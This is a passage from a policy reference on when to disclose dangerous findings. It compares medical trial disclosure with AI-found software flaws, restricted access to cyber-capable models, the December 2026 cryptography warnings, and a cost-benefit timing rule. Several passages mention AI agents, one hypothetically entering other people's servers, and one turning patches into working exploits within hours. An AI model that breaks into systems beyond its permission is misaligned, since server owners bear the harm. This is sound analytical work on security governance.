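Editors could ask reviewers to consider harm as well as soundness, and biology journals have tried this. In February 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, a group of editors, including those of *Nature* and *Science*, said they would sometimes ask authors to change a paper, or refuse to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its benefit.

The best-known test came in 2011, when two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on bird flu viruses they had engineered to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people in flu studies. In December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after examining revised versions, and both journals had published the papers by the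 end of June.

This shows that journals can hold a paper back for months because of its danger, but also that they consider the danger late. By the time the board made its recommendation, the viruses already existed and the leader of one team had described the work at a scientific meeting. Whether or not the board was right to change its mind, the experiments were already done and a journal could not prevent them. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy to review certain kinds of hazardous biology while agencies were deciding on and overseeing funding, when officials could still change the research.

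AI conferences began considering the possible harms of papers later, and have mostly relied on authors to do it. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to state its broader impact on society, and reviewers could refer worrying papers to ethics experts. The conference later replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors now answer questions about possible harmful uses, and about safeguards if they release a model or data set with a high risk of misuse. In the same checklist, NeurIPS encourages them to provide code and data so that others can reproduce the results. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict when a paper is about attacking computers, and an author who wants the paper accepted usually decides how to resolve the conflict.

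The *Leiden Declaration* also leaves the judgment to individuals. It insists on peer review for correctness, but asks mathematicians to weigh the ethical consequences of their work and to withdraw from it if necessary. A conscientious author may well do this better than a busy outside reviewer. But relying on authors' judgment does not guard against those who are careless or who misjudge, in good faith, what an attacker could do.

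Better reviewers would help with some of this. A conference could send every paper that describes an attack to security specialists, who might persuade authors to warn the software maker before publication. That would be worth doing, although someone would first have to find the dangerous papers among the more than 20,000 that a conference like NeurIPS received in 2025. But specialists couldn't recall a preprint, and authors could post a rejected paper on their own website. Many of the most capable AI systems also never come before a conference, because the companies that build them announce the systems' capabilities in blog posts.

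Review inside a company happens before any preprint, early enough for DeepMind's managers, for instance, to stop a dangerous paper while only their own staff have read it. They can just as easily stop an embarrassing paper, and outsiders would have no way to know which kind they had stopped.

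## Can a finding be disclosed in part?

Journals and conferences usually publish a dangerous result in full or not at all, but researchers can also publish a warning and withhold the details someone would need to cause harm. NIH's clinical alerts did something similar for drug trials. An alert could include everything a doctor needed, because nobody could use it as a weapon. But attackers can learn where to look from a security warning that specifies exactly what defenders need to repair.

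### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security's usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows these steps:

1. The team reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker gets a deadline of 90 days, or 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw.
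3. The maker writes and tests a patch.
4. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, so that customers know to install it.
5. Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway.

The deadline keeps pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after each private report, listing the maker, the product and the deadline's date. Companies that build on the product then know a patch is coming. The notice doesn't describe the flaw, but attackers can learn from it which product has one.

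The fifth step, holding back the write-up for another 30 days, has lost much of its value. It depends on flaws being hard to work out from the patch alone, but the PaperCut attacker's AI agents worked one out within hours. The delay now mainly hinders people without such tools.

### PHP and the danger of leaks

Coordinated disclosure also depends on everyone keeping quiet until the patch is ready. In October 2026, word leaked early about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and had reported them privately. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The PHP project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

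The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. They could do this without waiting for more details, since an owner who knows only that PHP has a serious flaw can still close a site for a while. The drawback was that readers couldn't use the sites as usual.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. The outcome was much better than many had feared, though five days is too short to be sure.

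The usual remedy for leaks is to tell fewer people and keep the secret for less time. For example, Linux distributors share unpatched flaws on a private mailing list that limits secrecy to 14 days. A project can also prepare to release its patch early if word gets out. The PHP case gives this some support, since the fixes came out before any known mass attack, but one case can't show how much of that was luck.

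### Giving defenders the model first

When a finding is about what an AI model can do, the developer has no patch to release but can restrict access to the model so that defenders use it before attackers can. Research agencies already restrict some data sets similarly. NIH, for example, requires scientists to apply for access to certain genetic data, mainly to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples.

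Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. These organizations were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to groups that look after open-source software.

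OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. This gives ordinary users more of the model's benefits, but it relies on safeguards to keep everyone except the testers from using the restricted capabilities.

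Some critics of the Mythos release thought that calling a product too dangerous to sell was good advertising for it. AISLE, a security company, reported that small, cheap models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. If so, restricting Mythos gave defenders less time than it seemed. But AISLE had shown the models the relevant pieces of code, and finding the right piece among millions of lines is a large part of the work. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos anyway, through an outside contractor's systems.

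The more lasting objection is that access is unequal. A small hospital or a bank in a poor country may run the same software as Anthropic's partners. It benefits when they fix a shared program, but it can't use the model to search its own programs, and an attacker with a similar model could search them. Developers can reduce this inequality by admitting more organizations in stages, starting with those that maintain widely used software. Anthropic took a step in that direction by admitting 40 additional organizations, but we can't tell from their number how much safer anyone outside the program became.

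### Overloaded maintainers

Finding flaws early protects people only if someone fixes them, and a model can find flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them. This probably helps explain why so few of Project Glasswing's findings had been published as flaws when Garrity counted them, though some findings may have been duplicates or mistakes.

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because poor AI-written reports were taking up their time. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send in reports of real flaws as well as worthless ones.

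A better remedy is for the finder to check each report before sending it and to include a patch if possible. Anthropic hired security contractors to review the model's findings before passing them on. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they examined by hand. This is decent evidence that a company can send maintainers accurate reports, but it doesn't show that maintainers could keep up with them, since each flaw would still need to be repaired.

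Money for maintainers would help with that. Anthropic's offer included up to 25 times as much in credits for running its models as in donations, although organizations can also use the credits to write patches. Without enough people to test and install those patches, finding more flaws mainly creates more secrets that someone has to protect.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Some weaknesses have no maker who could issue a fix. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. The most widely used systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem. If someone finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, people have to switch to another system, because nobody can patch the mathematics.

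On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says they have always existed, but does not name any affected system. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

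The companies did give defenders information they could act on. The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer systems designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

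Naming a safe replacement is a good way to disclose a finding in part, because defenders need to know which system to switch to more than they need to know exactly what is wrong with the old one. But it also gives attackers some information, since each system that officials call safe is one fewer to examine.

### Briefing governments first

The companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The NSA had also briefed Britain. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed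 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He declined to say which algorithms it affected. His agency kept its timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The companies' own deadline is more than three years earlier.

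Briefing governments first makes sense because they run the networks that foreign spies most want to read, and they can press thousands of organizations to act at once. But an agency that breaks codes may prefer a weakness to stay secret. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, raises this conflict in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), asking whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Soghoian acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. If the agency did know, an earlier warning could have made a rushed change unnecessary.

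The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, and argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in these decisions. The proposal is sensible but untested here. The NSA did warn the public in this case, which counts a little against the fear that it would keep the companies' findings for its own use.

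### A week of guessing

The officials tried to warn people without helping attackers, and they left the public confused about how serious the problem was.

| Date | Who spoke | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, published with its papers |
| 2 December | NSA | The private discoveries contribute to a "significant threat" |
| 2 December | NSA and two other US offices | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
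| 2 December | Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | Assume RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | The discovery is valid, but there is no immediate threat |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses are real, but not an immediate threat |

Many people confused Anthropic's November papers, which concerned the new standards, with the private discoveries, which concerned older cryptography already in use. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the disclosure as messy and says that, without details, speculation became increasingly dire. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days.

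Investors reacted too. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and by 3 December its price had hit a two-year low, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) notes that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. After the statement of 5 December, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Traders were also reacting to rumors from the week before, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the official warnings.

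Engineers meanwhile tried to work out what the officials had not said. The NSA had advised operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, noticed that the list covered 256-bit elliptic curves but did not single out RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. They include P-256, which many websites use to prove their identity.

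Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so it would probably have given the same advice without a new attack. But other hints supported Valsorda's reading. On 3 December, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack takes less computation than it should. According to int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, Google's Chrome team said the same day that from March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organizations that vouch for websites.

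None of this confirms which system is weak. If Valsorda is right, the warning gave away much of what the companies meant to withhold, and a foreign laboratory now knows which system to target with its own models. If he is wrong, defenders may spend the next few months replacing the wrong system first. His advice also conflicts with Prince's. Valsorda would let an organization that can't yet adopt a post-quantum system use RSA for a while, but Prince told people to assume that RSA was affected. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version, which an administrator with old equipment needed to know on 2 December.

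A careful warning can avoid some of this. The agencies could have agreed on one description of the danger before they spoke, and said at the start that the private discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Caputo and colleagues explain that the companies and the government did coordinate their statements on 5 December, partly to avoid another such week, but this was three days after the alarm.

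### When there is no patch

Weak cryptography has to be replaced, which takes much longer than installing an update because both ends of a connection must support the new system and some equipment stays in use for decades. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline.

Waiting also does harm, even if nobody can carry out the attack yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Changing systems in 2027 won't protect a message that someone recorded in 2026, so each month of continued use adds to what an attacker might one day decode. Outsiders can't estimate how much of this harm came from secrecy, because the companies are withholding the dates they found the weaknesses.

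People can prepare before they know which system will fail. They can use a hybrid, which combines two kinds of cryptography so that an attacker has to break both, or design software so that engineers can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. Some evidence suggests that a large change is possible. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. For them, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) gave the right advice, which was to keep software up to date. Equipment that nobody updates is harder to change, and the traffic figure doesn't include it.

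Google DeepMind faced an easier choice in early November, when it announced two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found within weeks, with guidance from human experts. According to a report on Digg, one gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys in bulk. Google named the algorithm, so owners of old systems could learn exactly what to replace. Standards bodies had told people to stop using keys this short more than a decade earlier, and longer ones were readily available. Naming P-256, if that is the weak system, would expose much more that people can't quickly change.

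Anthropic had disclosed more in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature system, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold the details, and other cryptographers could learn from them.

### Taking the claim on trust

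A warning without evidence is open to the original complaint about science by press conference. In December the public had only the word of two companies with products to sell and of governments that would not give details. The British confirmation suggests the claim is true, but people were making expensive decisions without being able to check it.

One remedy is to show the evidence privately to independent experts. Anthropic gave its November papers to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They were members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new 21-member body that advises researchers on disclosing advances. On the day the papers came out, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks and would also need a large quantum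 computer. It recommended that people keep moving to the new standards.

This worked well as a check because readers got the claim, the evidence and an outside judgment together. It worked less well at preventing alarm, because the group's website went up before its statement was ready. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) observes that people took the existence of a review group as a sign of catastrophe, and thinks commentators should have waited for the disclosure. That is fair when an explanation is a few days away, but less useful for the private discoveries, which nobody has promised to explain. Independent reviewers also do little to reassure the public if they can't speak. Soghoian wrote on 4 December that academic cryptographers had been largely silent about the private discoveries, and understood that those who knew the details had been sworn to secrecy.

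A finder can sometimes prove a result by using it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK takes only a few hours, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers secret keys. A company could keep the code private and still prove that the attack works by taking a public key from outsiders and signing a message that only the key's owner should be able to sign. This would not work for an attack that is faster than expected but still takes too much computation to run. Green says that such claims often need human experts to check them, even when there is a formal proof.

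Cryptographers have a more general tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Google Quantum AI used one in March 2026, after its researchers designed more efficient instructions for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves on a future quantum computer. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic parts of a quantum computer, could do it in minutes, though no such machine exists. Publishing the instructions would have let everyone check the work, but future attackers could have used them.

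The proof works in roughly this way:

1. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the secret instructions, so they can't change them later.
2. A public program tests whether the instructions give correct answers and counts how many resources they need.
3. The researchers run the program on the secret instructions, and produce a mathematical proof that it ran correctly and that the instructions passed.
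4. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the instructions.

Unlike a press release, the proof doesn't require readers to trust Google about whether the instructions exist or how large they are. But it covers only what the program tests, so a mistake in that program could let a false claim through. The estimate of 500,000 qubits also depends on how well future quantum computers will work, which the proof can't establish.

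A fingerprint is also useful on its own. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it published fingerprints of reports on flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by April, but not that the flaw was real, and readers can't confirm even the date until the patch is out.

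Neither method fully solves the problem of December. A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence but reveals the claim being proved, and a useful claim about a broken algorithm would have to name the algorithm. Google could publish its proof because everyone already knew that a large enough quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI could show a similar proof to reviewers in private, but publishing it would reveal which system to attack.

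## Which features decide whether quick disclosure is the right default?

In 1990 a doctor could act on the news about steroids the same day, and nobody could use it to hurt a patient. Some AI findings have both advantages, but many have only one or neither.

| Feature | HIV trials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act on the news, and how soon? | Doctors, within a day if pharmacies stock the drug | A software maker or server owner, sometimes within hours; other developers, before their next training run |
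| Can anyone turn it to harm? | Almost never | Often, if it includes the enabling detail |
| Must someone build a defense first? | No, the drug already exists | Usually, for a software flaw; for some capabilities nobody knows of one |
| How soon would others find it? | After another trial, which takes years | Within days for some flaws, within months for many model capabilities |
| How reliable are early claims? | Good for a large randomized trial, if officials keep to what it measured | Good for a checked proof or a working exploit, poor for claims about a model outsiders can't test |
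| Can people undo a mistake? | They can change the advice, but not the harm already done | They can correct a report, but can't recall released weights |
| Do those who choose the timing bear the risk? | Not at first; patients later won seats on committees | Rarely |

The possibility of misuse matters most, because without it the main argument for secrecy disappears. Google's account of its training accident is no more useful to criminals than the results of a drug trial, so the case for disclosing it early is as good as it was for HIV research. Criminals could use a working method for breaking into servers, so the argument for secrecy still applies there. The right default therefore depends more on the kind of finding than on whether it comes from medicine or AI.

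When people can misuse a finding, the right time to disclose it depends on how long defenders need. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws privately and gives software makers 120 days to fix them. The median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it has not yet made the typical maker faster at fixing them. Attackers need far less time. Among flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues saw no trend in that figure, although some security firms report that attacks now come sooner.

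Early claims can be reliable in both fields, but some take much longer to check than others. Services Australia confirmed OpenAI's report about its server within five days. Doctors needed years to learn whether early AZT lengthened lives, so a mistaken announcement could do harm for much longer.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that some disclosures, such as the release of a model's weights, can't be reversed. According to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a developer also can't ensure that every copy receives safety updates. A company that stays silent can still publish later, which is a reason to wait when the facts are unclear. But silence can also have irreversible effects, since a patient may die before hearing of a treatment.

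### A rule for timing

The following rule is this reference's own. It compares disclosing a result now with disclosing it after a set delay. Disclosing now is right when:

**p × (lives saved by acting earlier) > (1 − p) × (harm from a false alarm) + p × (extra misuse during the delay)**

Here p is the chance that the result is true. The rule also works with another unit, such as break-ins, as long as all three harms use the same one.

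The false-alarm term includes only harm that waiting would prevent. Reviewers did not catch the mistake about early AZT, so a few more months of review would not have prevented most of the harm, and that portion does not belong in the sum.

The misuse term needs a similar limit, because publishing a flaw adds to misuse only on days when attackers could not have used it anyway. Suppose a company plans to keep a flaw secret for 90 days. If customers install a patch on day 40, attackers can't use the flaw after that, so publishing today adds at most 40 days of attacks. If a criminal finds the flaw on day 10, that criminal's later attacks would have happened without publication, so only the first ten days count. The count stops at the patch or the rediscovery, whichever comes first. From day 10, secrecy also does harm, because attackers know about the flaw and the owners of vulnerable computers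 do not. Faster rediscovery therefore reduces the misuse term and increases the benefit of acting early.

Both cutoffs are simplifications. A fix protects people only once they install it. In one older measurement that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Publication also gives a flaw to everyone, when the one criminal who had found it may have been using it quietly.

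The rule accounts for discoveries by people who would misuse a result, but not for the chance that another laboratory will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe were right to leave out that chance, because laboratories can agree to delay publishing together, while such an agreement would not stop a criminal who finds a flaw alone.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, finds a similar pattern in a more elaborate model of AI release. Withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If a well-funded attacker can steal or build a substitute sooner than a small hospital can, secrecy may mainly hold back the hospital. In the simplest version of Commey's model, broad release becomes better than restriction once attackers find substitutes quickly enough. But if many casual criminals would use the AI model and have no substitute, restriction can be better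 no matter how quickly other attackers find one.

Giving defenders early access also has limits. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put their protection in place, and attackers need three months on average to find a substitute. With a one-year head start, defenders are protected before attackers catch up in only 11% of cases. A longer head start hardly helps, because the defenders are too slow.

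The rule also assumes that the date of the fix is set, although a deadline can bring it forward. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier economic model in which the best deadline gives the maker enough time to write a patch, but not enough to ignore the problem. Someone who reports many flaws should therefore set a general deadline in advance and keep to it, even if the rule would favor a longer wait for a particular flaw.

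### Five worked cases

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Only the 380 deaths in the first row are based on evidence. That figure is the middle estimate for a five-month delay in the steroid news, and it rests partly on guesses.

| Case and length of delay | Unit | p | Saved by acting earlier | Harm from a false alarm | Extra misuse | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
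| Trial shows that a drug saves lives, 5 months | Deaths | 0.95 | 380 | 200 | 0 | 361 | 10 | Disclose now |
| Uncertain safety warning about a drug, 6 months | Deaths or severe birth defects | 0.2 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 12 | 40 | Wait |
| Unpatched software flaw, 30 days | Break-ins | 1 | 20 | 0 | 160 | 20 | 160 | Wait |
| AI incident report, 30 days | Break-ins | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.7 | Disclose now |
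| Method that gives a model a dangerous capability, no known defense, 1 year | Deaths | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 901 | Wait |

When nobody can misuse a result, as in the drug trial, the decision depends on whether p, the probability that the result is true, is high enough. Disclosing now is better if p is greater than the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the lives saved. Here that threshold is 200 ÷ 580, or about 34%, so doctors would not need to be nearly certain. They would need much more certainty about a riskier drug. If a mistaken announcement would kill ten times as many people as a correct one would save, p would have to be above 91%.

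The figures for the drug warning describe a signal like the one about dolutegravir, but they are not estimates for that drug. They assume that officials respond to the warning by restricting a drug many patients need. If officials instead told patients about the possible danger and let them choose, the harm from a false alarm might fall from 50 to 5. The right side would then be 4 and disclosing now would be better, so how officials respond to an uncertain warning can matter more than when they issue it.

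Suppose someone finds a software flaw, and attackers who know about it can break into ten systems a day. Owners who know about it can stop a fifth of those attacks, for example by shutting a service down. If the flaw isn't published, an attacker finds it on day 20. Everyone gets a patch on day 30. Publishing today would add eight break-ins a day for the first 20 days, or 160 in total, and prevent two a day for the last ten days, or 20 in total. The finder should therefore tell the software's maker immediately and keep the flaw from the public, as in coordinated disclosure.

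**The incident report.** A company sees signs that its AI agent has entered other people's servers, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the signs are right. An early notice lets owners check their systems and other developers fix their tests. If the notice is wrong, some staff waste a day or two. But if it included a working exploit for an unpatched server, the extra misuse might rise from 2 to 12, which would bring the right side to 8.7, more than the 7 on the left. The company should send the exploit only to those who can fix the flaw, and publish the rest of the notice.

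In the **dangerous method** row, the assumed harm from publishing is a one-in-1,000 increase, over the year, in the chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 deaths on average. The assumed benefit is 100 lives saved, because researchers who hear about the method a year sooner can prepare defenses. Withholding is therefore better by about ten to one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that it would be irresponsible to release the weights of a model that could help nonexperts engineer biological weapons, and that developers should weigh harms and benefits instead of promising openness in advance.

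### When rediscovery changes the answer

The software case flips if attackers find the flaw soon enough.

| Day an attacker finds the flaw | Break-ins if the finder publishes today | Break-ins if the finder waits 30 days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 290 | Publish |
| 3 | 240 | 270 | Publish |
| 6 | 240 | 240 | Equal |
| 10 | 240 | 200 | Wait |
| 20 | 240 | 100 | Wait |
| Not before the patch | 240 | 0 | Wait |

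The turning point is day 6 because owners can stop a fifth of attacks without a patch, and a fifth of 30 days is six. In general, immediate publication is better if:

**days until an attacker finds the flaw < share of attacks owners can stop without a patch × days until the patch**

If owners can do nothing without a patch, immediate publication never wins, however quickly attackers find the flaw.

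Rediscovery used to be fairly rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people found 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the share of flaws that were rediscovered at 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android phones. For Android and the Chrome browser, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

AI seems to have made it more common for several people to find the same bug independently. Developers of Samba, a program that lets different operating systems share files, receive perhaps a third of valid security bugs more than once, according to Bagnall (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In the same mailing-list discussion, Greg KH (2026), a longtime Linux developer, reported that different groups were finding the same bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system,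 within a few days. That spring, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw broke the embargo within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

The kernel's developers responded by changing their rules. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that their new documentation asks people to treat bugs found with AI "as public", because several researchers tend to find them at the same time. One contributor disagreed in a kernel mailing-list thread titled *Documentation*, replying that AI makes a bug easier to notice, but that this is a poor reason to disclose it immediately.

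The arithmetic gives that contributor some support. Suppose attackers find a third of such flaws on the first day and none of the others before the patch. With the numbers used above, waiting leads to an average of 100 break-ins per flaw and immediate publication leads to 240. Immediate publication would lead to fewer break-ins only if attackers found more than 80% of the flaws on the first day. Duplicate reports are also an imperfect guide, because criminals usually don't report the flaws they find.

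The kernel developers' better argument is that they work quickly. If they can merge a fix within days, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret for long. But users must still install the fix, and Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. This favors an embargo of a few days over months of secrecy or no embargo at all.

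Publishing the dangerous method becomes the better choice if attackers would find it on their own within about 36 days, but only if publication would save 100 lives. If defenders can do nothing with the news, publishing doesn't help, even though quick rediscovery makes secrecy pointless.

For many AI capabilities, other developers seem to catch up within months. Lbath and colleagues report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 developed complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models were about eight months behind. The gap can also be small in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the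 company's best closed model in a pre-release test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. A company that withholds a capability should therefore expect months of protection and plan how to use them.

### If nobody knows the numbers

A critic could object that the rule makes guesses look more precise than they are, and Commey's results partly support this objection. Commey compared four ways of releasing a model across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each was best in some of them. Strictly controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions covered a narrow range, and in 32.3% when they covered a wide one. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find reasonable-looking numbers to produce it.

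But people who refuse to estimate still have to choose when to disclose. A company that takes 29 days to warn a server's owner has acted as if the warning were not worth sending sooner, whether or not anyone made an estimate. Writing the estimates down lets other people dispute them.

The rule is most useful for finding where the answer changes. In the drug trial, waiting makes sense only to someone who believes the result has less than about a one-in-three chance of being true. Few people would believe that of a large randomized trial that a monitoring board had stopped early. The decision about the drug warning is closer, and the calculation shows that the first thing to find out is whether officials will restrict the drug.

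This defense fails for the dangerous method. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing becomes the better choice if it raises the chance of the attack by less than about one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000 for an attack that has never happened.

### Rare catastrophes

A related problem is that anyone can make the misuse term larger by imagining a worse disaster, until no benefit could justify publishing. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people also averages 1,000 deaths. Commey's model does not solve this, because the value society places on avoiding a catastrophe is one of its inputs.

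One feature is whether publication could plausibly lead to disaster. Anyone who wants secrecy should be able to explain who would use the finding, what else they would need, and why they could not already do it. Withholding a warning that would help governments prepare for an engineered disease could also allow a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to count only the disaster that publication might cause.

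When there is a plausible route, a fixed limit is a better basis for a decision than the average. Researchers should not publish details that would let someone use a method for mass killing when nobody has a defense against it. They should share those details only with people who can work on a defense, and review the decision regularly. A fixed limit will sometimes hold back useful research, so it should apply to very few findings. It would not cover ordinary software flaws, mathematical proofs or most incident reports.

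### Who should decide?

The people who estimate the harms may also have a stake in the answer. A company that admits its agent broke into a server may lose customers or face a lawsuit, while the server's owner bears much of the harm from silence. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without some protection from liability, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others understand the risks. Such protection should cover only the disclosure, because a company that was also protected from liability for the break-in would have less reason to prevent another.

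HIV research had a similar problem, and activists partly solved it. Padamsee (2018) reports in *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* that by the end of the 1980s they had won seats for patients and lay experts on federal decision-making committees. *Disentangling Public Participation In Science and Biomedicine* describes the activists as more interested in influencing decisions than in directly controlling them.

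Patients now sit on the committees of many HIV trials. *Models and impact of patient and public involvement* examined ten studies at a British trials unit. Five had a patient or community representative on the steering committee, which oversees a trial, and three had one on the management group. Some trials also put a patient on the monitoring board. The plan for a trial among young people with HIV in Nigeria, *Adolescent Coordinated Transition (ACT) to improve health outcomes*, gave a patient advocate one of the board's five seats. That board could recommend stopping the trial if it was harming people.

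One seat in five does not give patients control, and representatives may not have their neighbors' trust. *The role of community advisory boards in community-based HIV clinical trials* reports interviews in Tanzania with board members and others involved in HIV trials. According to the interviews, the boards helped to weigh risks and deal with rumors, but some people saw board members more as beneficiaries of the trial's money than as representatives of the community. Still, a patient on a monitoring board can object before the decision, which most people exposed to AI risk cannot do.

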